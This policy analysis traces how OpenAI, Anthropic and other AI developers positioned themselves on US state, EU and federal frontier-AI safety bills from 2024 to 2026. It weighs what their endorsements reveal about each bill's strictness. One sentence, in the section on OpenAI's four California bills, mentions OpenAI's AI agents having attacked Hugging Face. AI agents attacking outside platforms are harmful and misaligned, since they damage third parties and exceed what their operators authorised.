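Astral Codex Ten dismissed the first reason as insincere because neither supporters nor opponents had been asking for rules on small models. The blog was writing for the losing side, but its criticism had merit, since a governor whose main worry was that a bill covered too little would not normally reject the coverage it did offer.

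But Newsom also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act, and he commissioned expert recommendations for a future law. Developers could now expect him to reject a bill like SB 1047 and to favor one that followed his experts' advice.

### How SB 53 got narrower

The governor's working group published a report in June 2025 recommending transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to match. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the report contained no serious discussion of liability. SB 53 left out SB 1047's special liability rules, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

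The summer version of SB 53 included independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before the final votes. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Politico reported in a headline that the last changes came "with apparent input from OpenAI" and others, which suggests that OpenAI had some influence but does not show which changes it wanted. The loss of the audits mattered most, because the state would now depend largely on whistleblowers and the companies' own reports to learn whether a developer was following its safety plan.

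SB 53 was stricter than SB 1047, the 2024 bill, in one respect. SB 1047 allowed a fine for failing to publish a plan only if the failure led to harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows a fine for the failure itself. This provision resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, and SB 53 also adopted the 15-day reporting deadline Anthropic had requested.

On August 11, before legislators removed the audits, OpenAI proposed to Newsom that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had said it intended to sign the code and was already working with the federal government, so it would have qualified almost at once.

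OpenAI said it wanted to avoid duplication, which is a real burden when two governments ask for the same document in different forms. But the EU code, as Transformer pointed out, requires safety plans and model reports without requiring companies to publish them in full, and publication was the main purpose of SB 53. A federal testing agreement might cover even less of what the bill required. OpenAI's proposal could have left every duty in California's law in place while exempting the largest developers from all of them.

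Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted in the same article, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Whatever OpenAI's motive, the proposal would have weakened the law.

Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily bear, which is the opposite of what a company trying to use SB 53 against start-ups would have requested.

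### Anthropic's endorsement and the reaction to the law

On September 8, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. The bill still needed final approval from the legislature and Governor Newsom's signature. KQED reported that large business and technology groups still opposed it and that Anthropic's support might help persuade Newsom. The endorsement therefore mattered somewhat, even though Transformer had already quoted a forecast that gave the bill about a 75% chance of becoming law.

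Anthropic's reasons were partly the same as in 2024. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic already did what the bill required and was growing fast, so other large companies could manage it too. He also liked the exemption for smaller companies and said Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition or be accused of it.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is harder to reconcile with what the company had said a year earlier. In an August 2024 letter, it listed three elements that any law should have, including a strong incentive to make safety plans effective. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines a company for breaking its plan but not for writing a weak one, and it does not strengthen liability.

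The improvements Anthropic wanted after SB 53 included more detail about testing, but not liability or the audits that legislators had just removed. It may have changed its mind, or preferred a law Newsom would sign to a better one he would veto. Either way, its endorsement did not mean that SB 53 met the standard Anthropic had set.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic applauded the law, and a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward harmonization with federal rules, although the law lets federal rules replace only the duty to report incidents. These statements were only praise after the signing, but they suggest that OpenAI and Meta found the law tolerable, since neither had spoken as favorably about SB 1047.

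### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, which New York legislators passed in June 2025, kept much of what California was giving up. Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the time that the company had no official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who introduced the bill, replied that it applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on computing.

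Trade groups lobbied against the bill through the autumn. In December Governor Hochul proposed replacing most of it with language from SB 53, and she and the sponsors then agreed on a compromise.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed in December 2025 | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | Hochul, following California |
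| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Hochul, following California |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Hochul wanted lower fines, and the sponsors kept a higher one for repeat violations |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | No change, because the sponsors resisted California's 15 days |
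| Supervision | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Settled between Hochul and the sponsors |

Most of these changes went in the direction the industry wanted, and the maximum fines fell by 90%. But the governor formally proposed them, and her office could have had its own reasons for wanting to match California. The revenue threshold fits Clark's concern about smaller companies, but that doesn't show that Anthropic caused it.

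After Hochul signed the law, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it and called for federal legislation. Anthropic's change of tone since June is consistent with a preference for the narrower text, but this praise, too, came after the signing.

SB 53 had changed the choice in New York. A developer that already had to follow California's rules would spend little more to comply with a second law with nearly the same wording, while the June version would have added a release ban and much larger fines. A company that welcomed the December text might only have been relieved to have one set of rules.

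### Signing the European code

The EU's AI Act placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2025. That July, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice explaining how to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but those that do not sign it must show compliance another way.

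OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act required.

The Act was already law when the companies signed the code, so their signatures, which people sometimes cite as support for European regulation, show only that they considered the code a cheaper or safer way to comply. Suppose complying with the Act costs a company €20 million a year if it follows the code and €30 million if it designs its own approach. The company should sign even if it would pay lobbyists €15 million to get the Act repealed. Signing therefore doesn't show whether a company thinks the Act is too strict. Google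 signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta's refusal is just as easy to misread, since Meta still has to obey the Act. If its complaint was correct, the code was stricter than the law it was meant to explain. But Meta may also have refused because it expected its own approach to be cheaper or wanted to publicly oppose European rules, and neither motive would be evidence of how strict the code was.

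xAI's partial signature is somewhat more informative, because it separated safety rules from the rest. Signing the safety chapter fits with Musk's support for SB 1047, and it makes a general hostility to safety rules less likely as an explanation for what xAI did.

In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California accept its signature on the EU's AI code of practice in place of compliance with state law. If California had agreed, signing the code would have benefited OpenAI outside Europe as well.

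### Did support grow as the bills got weaker?

The positions of five developers suggest a less tidy pattern than the usual story of companies warming to weaker bills.

| Developer | SB 1047, late August 2024 | SB 53, by September 8, 2025 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits probably exceed costs | Endorsed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for other ways to comply | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | No endorsement | Signed |
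| Meta | Opposed | No endorsement | Refused |
| xAI | Musk in favor | No endorsement | Signed one chapter |

Opposition softened between 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic went from cautious approval to a full endorsement, but the number of developers in favor did not grow. On a generous count, two of the five favored SB 1047, and one endorsed the much weaker SB 53 while it was pending. Those figures give a likelihood ratio of 2, which would make an endorsement a sign that a bill is strong. Two bills and five companies are too few to support that conclusion, but the figures fit poorly with the claim that companies back only weak laws.

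The clearest evidence that weaker bills attract more company support comes from Anthropic in the summer of 2024. In four weeks it moved from not supporting SB 1047 to thinking that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Newsom and Congress had not changed, and Anthropic's own safety practices were much the same, but the bill had been amended, mostly to make it less strict. The weaker version did attract more support in this case, though bargaining may also have played a part, because withholding support could still win concessions in July but very few by late August, when the session was nearly over.

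The change in the companies' positions between SB 1047 and SB 53 is much harder to explain, because so much else changed too. Newsom had shown that he would veto a strict bill and had commissioned the outline of a milder one. After the veto, some of SB 1047's supporters warned that the industry would face a harsher bill next time, written with unions and other critics of technology. In July 2025 the US Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so companies could no longer count on Congress to stop the states. By the fallback rule, a modest California law that other states might copy would have become more attractive even if its text had stayed the same.

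The companies' own practices had also moved closer to what the bills required. Meta and xAI now had safety plans too, so a duty to have one was less of a burden for them than it would have been a year earlier. But this explanation is incomplete, because Wiener had said that SB 1047, too, would only write into law the testing that companies had already promised the White House, and most of them still fought it. They had promised to test their models, but not to accept a ban on releasing some of them or liability if the testing proved inadequate.

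A company's endorsement of a mild bill also doesn't show the strictest bill it would accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but its 2024 letter suggests that it could have accepted a considerably stronger law. OpenAI's record before 2026 contains no comparable statement. It had proposed licensing when no bill was pending, opposed SB 1047, and asked for a way around SB 53, which required little more than OpenAI already did. That OpenAI didn't endorse SB 53 is therefore not evidence that the bill was strong.

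## Company positions on state AI bills in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators considered two very different bills on the most capable AI models in a single session, and OpenAI and Anthropic took public positions on both. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this debate. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 came a year apart, and the governor's preferences and the companies' own safety practices changed in between.

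### The bill OpenAI backed in April

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February. Its central provision was a shield from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. According to PPC Land (2026), the disaster had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

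Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a standard test, and terrorists then used its model to make a pathogen that killed 500 people. The victims' families could normally sue for negligence. Under SB 3444, if the developer had published its safety documents, the families would have had to prove that it acted recklessly or intentionally. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that when a company does something highly dangerous, its state of mind typically doesn't matter (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

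The conditions for the shield were easy to meet. A developer needed no new safety protocol for a model if it expected no material difference in capabilities or risk from one it had already evaluated. It could also count as compliant by accepting the EU's safety requirements or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had asked California for much the same two options in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Cunningham called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", so OpenAI probably did more than endorse it.

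Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill, arguing that inconsistent state rules would create friction without improving safety much. A spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while letting people use the technology.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It instead backed SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That same month, another company supported SB 3444, which would reduce its own liability.

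In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the shield. She said the company had been "silent on the provision" and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. The shield was most of what SB 3444 did, though OpenAI may never have praised it by name. A company that supports only part of a bill can easily say which part, and OpenAI did so only after it was criticized.

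By then, OpenAI had little to lose by giving up the shield. Cunningham had told Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. A poll by the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, had found that 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if the shield had been likely to pass.

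### How SB 315 passed

Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on May 13 as part of a package of eight AI bills. SB 315 grew out of SB 3261, which Anthropic had supported in April, but left out that bill's protections for children. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 the same day, and a lobbyist for Anthropic told the Senate Executive Committee that his company supported it too.

The Senate amended the bill the following week. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, attributes the changes to recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not specify who wanted which change. The Republican leader, John Curran, had complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from working as an auditor. The amendments specified who could conduct an audit and what it should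 cover.

Some of the other amendments made the bill more demanding by expanding what safety plans had to contain and requiring large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. Others eased the burden on developers by protecting confidential information, stating that the bill created no civil liability, and moving the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Both companies had endorsed the bill before the deadline moved. Legislators might have promised the extra year privately, but neither company publicly made its support conditional on it.

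Trade associations objected mainly to the bill's audit requirement. NetChoice asked the House committee to reject the bill or at least remove the requirement, and suggested a study of whether qualified auditors existed. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Chamber of Progress and CCIA opposed the bill on similar grounds.

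Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. That complaint mostly doesn't apply, because companies below the $500 million revenue threshold are exempt. His better argument was that AI companies may soon grow enough for $500 million to be an ordinary revenue.

Industry associations often oppose AI bills, so the clause they object to is more informative than their opposition itself. They were willing to leave most of SB 315 alone if legislators removed its audit requirement. New York legislators had dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act because of industry opposition, according to Transformer. The associations evidently thought audits would change more than another set of published plans would.

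Their descriptions of the bill were less reliable. NetChoice's May 26 testimony criticized a definition of "child safety risk" that included severe emotional distress. That language resembles the child-protection provisions of SB 3261, which Edly-Allen had left out of SB 315, so NetChoice may have written part of its testimony about the older bill.

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, two weeks after Edly-Allen announced it. The House had been working separately on its own AI bills, and Moore reported on May 14 that it was an open question whether the two chambers would agree. The endorsements may have helped make the final votes so one-sided.

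Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* inferred from the endorsements that leading developers did not expect the bill to be onerous, but also called it the country's strictest to date. Both can be true, because a yearly audit can cost a large developer little and still give the public a check on its conduct that no earlier state law provided.

OpenAI's reasons for moving from SB 3444 to SB 315 in a month are less clear. Strategic accommodation is plausible because the House was considering a stricter bill, HB 4705, which included the child-protection duties that SB 315 lacked. But OpenAI may also have changed its mind about audits, or wanted to repair the damage from SB 3444. Accommodation is a poor explanation for Anthropic's endorsement, since Anthropic also supported the stricter House bill.

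### Opposing a bill through a trade association

A company that belongs to a trade association can say nothing about a bill, or even praise it, while helping to pay the association's lobbyists, who ask legislators to weaken it. NetChoice makes this easier by stating that its views are not necessarily its members' views, so legislators can't hold any particular member responsible for them.

A company can benefit from endorsing a bill while helping to fund an association that opposes it. In the earlier example, endorsing a bill that the company disliked raised the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points, at an expected cost of $500,000. If the association lowers the chance by the same five points, the effects cancel out. The company keeps the goodwill from its endorsement and pays only its membership dues.

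A trade association can act against a member's wishes. When California was considering SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic supported it, the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). An association may follow its most worried members or the ones that pay the most. Many members don't develop frontier models and may object mainly because they fear that later laws will cover them.

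Google, Meta and Amazon have long been members of both NetChoice and CCIA, so their money helped fund two of the groups that fought SB 315. That doesn't show that any of them asked for the campaign. American trade associations don't have to publish what each member pays, and their internal discussions are usually private. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights names only OpenAI and Anthropic as exceptions to the technology lobby's opposition. The associations' position is some evidence of what Google and Meta wanted, but weaker evidence than a signed letter would be.

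Andreessen Horowitz has funded groups on both sides of SB 315. It backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed the bill, and helps fund Leading the Future, a political group whose advocacy arm, Build American AI, expressed support for the bill after it had passed. Transformer describes Leading the Future as also backed by OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its donors. But OpenAI had made statements distancing itself from the group two weeks before Build American AI expressed support. OpenAI's own endorsement in May is much better evidence of its position than Build American AI's later support.

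For the same reason, a company's statement carries more weight when it contradicts an association the company funds, especially if it comes before the vote and addresses the clause the association is fighting. A company that stays silent while its association lobbies hard shouldn't be counted as neutral.

### Massachusetts and evaluations every four months

In July, soon after the Illinois law was signed, the Massachusetts Senate added AI rules that go further to a large economic development bill. The rules would require leading developers to have independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least once every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the findings would be public but that the state could not use them to halt development.

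The Massachusetts proposal also includes a yearly compliance review like the one in Illinois. The main difference is that evaluators would judge for themselves whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, regardless of the developer's safety plan. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

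Anthropic called the Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI and Google opposed it. On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill and said Massachusetts should copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

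OpenAI argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. Delay is a more serious objection than the evaluators' fees. If each review cost $4 million, three evaluations and a compliance review would cost $16 million a year, or 0.08% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion. A two-week delay to a product earning $10 million a day would cost $140 million. But the proposal, as Ryan describes it, requires reviews on a regular schedule and gives the state no power to stop a release. The amount of delay would depend on whether a developer could release a new model between reviews.

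Besides issuing a statement, Anthropic sponsored a survey by the MassINC Polling Group. The results, released the week of the Senate's vote, showed that 65% of residents were more concerned about AI's dangers than excited about its benefits, while 16% were more excited. Agency Checklists' *Poll* (2026) reports that voters supported the kind of rules in the Senate bill. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) adds that most wanted Massachusetts to lead on safety standards rather than wait for other states or Congress. A poll is cheap for a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, but sponsoring one is still spending money to help pass a bill.

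Anthropic's support also came when it could make a difference. The House had passed its version of the economic development bill 148–2 without any AI rules, and Governor Maura Healey's original proposal had none either. Healey was trying to attract AI companies to the state, which gave her a reason to listen to them. This endorsement was riskier than ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax because the Senate had already adopted the text.

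Massachusetts has no final law yet. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that a committee of six legislators from both chambers has been negotiating since July 30. In early December, one House negotiator said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then under negotiation between the chambers, while a Senate negotiator was optimistic. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027. The committee could also keep some AI rules but drop the evaluations, which would be close to what OpenAI requested.

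A smaller Senate amendment, in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), defined "covered employees" as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California uses almost the same definition in its whistleblower rules, although the Massachusetts bill goes well beyond existing law.

### OpenAI's four bills in California

On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four California bills awaiting Governor Newsom's decision, according to *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026). All four had some connection to AI safety, but they put the burden on different people.

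| Bill | What it would do | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Require independent assessments of AI risks | AI developers |
| AB 1405 | Set standards for AI auditors | Mainly auditors |
| SB 1119 | Protect children who use companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Make gene synthesis companies verify customers and check orders | Gene synthesis companies |

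OpenAI risked almost nothing by endorsing AB 1864, because companies that make genetic material would have to comply with it. The bill might be strict and valuable, but OpenAI's support does not show how strict it is, just as the railways' support for weight limits on trucks did not show that the railways could tolerate regulation. OpenAI could also benefit if other companies' safeguards made it harder for someone to use its models to build a biological weapon.

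AB 1405 is similar, since its standards would apply to auditors. It could still affect developers by making audits more rigorous. It would also weaken the associations' argument in Illinois that nobody had set standards for auditors.

SB 1119 would impose duties on OpenAI itself. The company's August 28 letter, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), "strongly" supported requirements to determine users' ages, identify risks to young people before releasing a product, and undergo independent audits. It also noted that ChatGPT already gave teenagers stronger default protections and offered parental controls. The bill would therefore require less change from OpenAI than from a competitor without such features.

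The letter also praised legislators for preserving features that OpenAI considered useful to teenagers, including responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It said that further study would offer chances to "improve key provisions". OpenAI evidently found both the duties and the exceptions acceptable. An endorsement that explains which details a company likes is more useful than a general statement of support for safety, because readers can compare the explanation with the bill.

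OpenAI's endorsement of SB 813 is the most surprising of the four, since the company had spent August resisting independent risk evaluations in Massachusetts. If Nair describes SB 813 correctly, OpenAI probably did not object to outside risk assessment in principle. The California assessments may have been less frequent or less intrusive than those proposed in Massachusetts. OpenAI was also under more pressure by September, after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

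Newsom signed AB 1864 on September 30 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). AB 1405 was not among the Assembly bills he signed that day. He had signed 13 bills on protecting children from technology on September 10 (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), but the outcomes of SB 1119, SB 813 and AB 1405 are unconfirmed. OpenAI took its position on all four bills while Newsom could still veto them, so its endorsements carry more weight than praise after signing would.

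### A common baseline or rising requirements

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they prefer a national standard to a collection of state laws, but they disagree about what states should do in the meantime.

OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws. Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, said the company's policy was now built around this goal, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He has called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that enough matching state laws can become a national standard without an act of Congress.

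Under this strategy, each new law may cost OpenAI little, just as New York's final text added little for developers already bound by SB 53. For example, if a company paid $4 million for the Illinois audit, and Massachusetts passed the same requirement and accepted the same report, the second law might add only a few thousand dollars in filing costs. OpenAI's request that Massachusetts copy Illinois is therefore weak evidence of how much additional regulation it would accept.

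A common baseline for state laws can still rise, and OpenAI has accepted a new duty at least once despite its preference for consistency. Illinois's SB 315 went beyond the California and New York laws, and Kudon complained that it broke the principle of three states following the same framework. OpenAI endorsed the bill anyway, and by August it was recommending Illinois as the model for Massachusetts.

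Anthropic wants states to keep adding duties while there is no federal standard. In July, Beauclarine Thomas, who handles its relations with state and local governments, praised Illinois for signing "the strongest AI safety bill" and said states were "in the driver's seat". Anthropic was already supporting a stricter proposal in Massachusetts. This position is harder to explain as a preference for cheap compliance, because each new bill would require Anthropic to do something that earlier laws did not.

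The Massachusetts proposal could still serve Anthropic's interests if competitors found frequent evaluations harder than Anthropic did, or if customers valued them. But those possible gains would not make the proposal less demanding.

Each strategy has a weakness. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked in an email quoted by Schweikert whether laws like SB 315 would lead to stronger rules or let "relatively modest" standards become the long-term norm. A common baseline makes weak long-term standards more likely if every state copies an inadequate law. If states keep adding duties, developers may have to redesign their compliance before anyone knows whether the previous requirements worked. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, and Massachusetts would be adding to an untested system.

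### What the disagreements reveal

The companies' positions on the main 2026 proposals follow a pattern that neither company's record would show alone.

| Proposal | Compared with the California and New York laws | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Weaker, with a shield from liability | Supported, then rejected the shield | Opposed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Stricter, with yearly audits | Endorsed | Endorsed |
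| Massachusetts | Stricter still, with evaluations every 120 days | Opposed | Endorsed |

Both companies endorsed SB 315, which was stricter than any frontier AI law a state had enacted, and Anthropic later endorsed something even stricter. This contradicts the rule that companies support only weak laws. All these laws may still be weak compared with licensing or a power to block dangerous models, but that judgment depends on the laws' text, not on who endorsed them.

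As of May, OpenAI had supported both the mild and the strict Illinois bills on frontier AI, while Anthropic had supported only the strict one. Only Anthropic's support, then, would have helped someone tell which bill was strict. With only two bills, this could easily be a coincidence, but it illustrates why the same endorsement can mean different things coming from different companies.

Disagreements between companies can be even more informative. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic supports 70% of strong bills and 50% of weak ones, OpenAI supports 30% of strong bills and 60% of weak ones, and the two decide independently. A reader initially gives a bill a 50% chance of being strong.

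| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the bill is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic supports it | 1.4 | 58% |
| OpenAI does not support it | 1.75 | 64% |
| Anthropic supports it and OpenAI does not | 2.45 | 71% |
| Both support it | 0.7 | 41% |

The ratio for the split is the product of the two separate ratios, 1.4 × 1.75 = 2.45. The split moves the reader further than either position alone because both point in the same direction. When both companies support a bill, their positions partly cancel out.

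The actual rates are unknown, and the pattern from 2026 doesn't fit 2025 very well. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI did not, even though SB 53 was milder than the Illinois bill that OpenAI endorsed in May 2026. Anyone who took that split as a sign of strictness would have overestimated how strict SB 53 was. OpenAI seems to have become more willing to accept regulation between the two bills, so the rates in any such calculation would need regular updating.

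In Massachusetts, OpenAI resisted a stricter successor to Illinois's SB 315, while Anthropic supported the new duties. A company that endorsed the Illinois law only because compliance was cheap should resist a stricter one, so low compliance costs are a more likely explanation for OpenAI's endorsement than for Anthropic's. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company could sincerely want yearly audits and also believe that evaluations every four months would delay useful security tools.

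The two companies may not be deciding independently, either. Munis describes the dispute over SB 3444 as the latest round in a continuing feud about safety and regulation. If Anthropic gains customers or recruits by appearing more cautious than OpenAI, it has a reason to support some bills because OpenAI opposes them. A split would then partly reflect the rivalry, and the likelihood ratio would be closer to 1 than the product of the two companies' separate ratios.

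## Company positions on federal AI proposals in 2026

Congress could settle the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in Massachusetts by barring states from requiring audits or evaluations of frontier models. The main federal proposals of 2026 would do that and also add federal duties. A company that endorses one of them is supporting both new federal rules and the removal of existing state rules, and its endorsement doesn't show which it wants more.

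### Subtracting what a federal law removes

A federal law can add duties and still leave developers with fewer of them, because preemption removes state laws and blocks later ones. Its strength is a net figure:

net strength = duties gained − state duties lost − (chance of later state duties × their value)

Suppose a reader gives points to each change under an invented federal law, according to how much it alters what developers do.

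| Change | Points |
|---|---|
| Gained: a federal security standard for model weights | +3 |
| Gained: incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72 | +1 |
| Lost: the yearly audit in Illinois | −3 |
| Blocked: evaluations in Massachusetts, worth 4 points and 50% likely | −2 |
| Total | −1 |

This law would weaken regulation, even though a summary of it would mention only new duties. That result depends on a forecast about the states. If the Massachusetts evaluations were given a 10% chance, 0.4 points would be subtracted for them instead of 2, and the law's net score would be +0.6. At 25%, the net score would be zero.

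People will disagree about the points. But anyone who leaves out the last subtraction assumes the states would have done nothing more, which is hard to believe after three of them passed laws within ten months.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add and remove

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23. The bill divides developers into three tiers. All developers above the states' computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

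The spending test covers some companies that the state laws mostly don't cover. A laboratory that had spent $1.5 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would have only light duties in California, but FRONTIER would require it to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor.

The bill would require every large developer to have a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own plan, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether the plan and safeguards are adequate. The organization would report its findings to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

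Unlike any enacted state law, FRONTIER includes a test of whether safeguards are adequate, but the test is loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, since the expected loss is $100 billion. The bill also doesn't directly fine a developer for rejecting a fix that the verifier recommends, although regulations could make some fixes mandatory.

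A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, which would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes this design because verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also praises its flexibility. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier could lose its license without having to compensate victims.

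Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that went 90 days without a required audit could owe $90 million. Both state attorneys general and the federal government could sue.

Under the strongest provision, the secretary of commerce could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, but until the secretary made the order final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

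In return, states could no longer adopt or enforce laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. "New" is ambiguous, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

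| Subject | Under the state laws | Under FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of safety plans | Developers decide most of them | A regulator sets minimum requirements |
| Compliance audits | Illinois only, from 2028 | Nationwide, within a year of enactment |
| Outside judgment of adequacy | None | Very large developers |
| Power to halt a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Stricter state rules later | Allowed | Blocked in the three areas |
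| Covering more developers | State legislatures can do it | Only Congress can, because the regulator may only raise the thresholds |

For the largest developers, this looks like a substantial net gain in strength. Two features could reduce it.

Preemption would begin on the day the bill became law, while the duty to publish and follow a safety plan would begin up to a year later. If Congress enacted FRONTIER on December 15, 2026, California could no longer enforce that part of SB 53 from that day, but the federal duty might not apply until December 15, 2027. The adequacy assessments would start a year after the first verifier with spare capacity received a license, or never if nobody qualified.

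The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identified the same problem in a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June. The blueprint's main requirements depended on testing methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. The institute warned against enacting preemption before the parts that would take longer to develop were ready.

FRONTIER's preemption would also have no end date. The sponsors' June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, had limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A press release on Capitol Releases says the sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing FRONTIER, which is true of the subjects it covers but not of its duration. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best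 federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. That judgment may not apply to the narrower July bill.

FRONTIER has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action through September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

### What OpenAI backed on September 15

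OpenAI's position on federal rules had already changed considerably. In March 2025, Chris Lehane proposed that companies voluntarily let a federal institute review their models in exchange for protection from state rules on frontier-model security (Insurance Journal, 2025). That would have clearly weakened regulation by replacing state duties with a voluntary review. By September 9, 2026, Lehane (2026) was asking for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and promising to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted.

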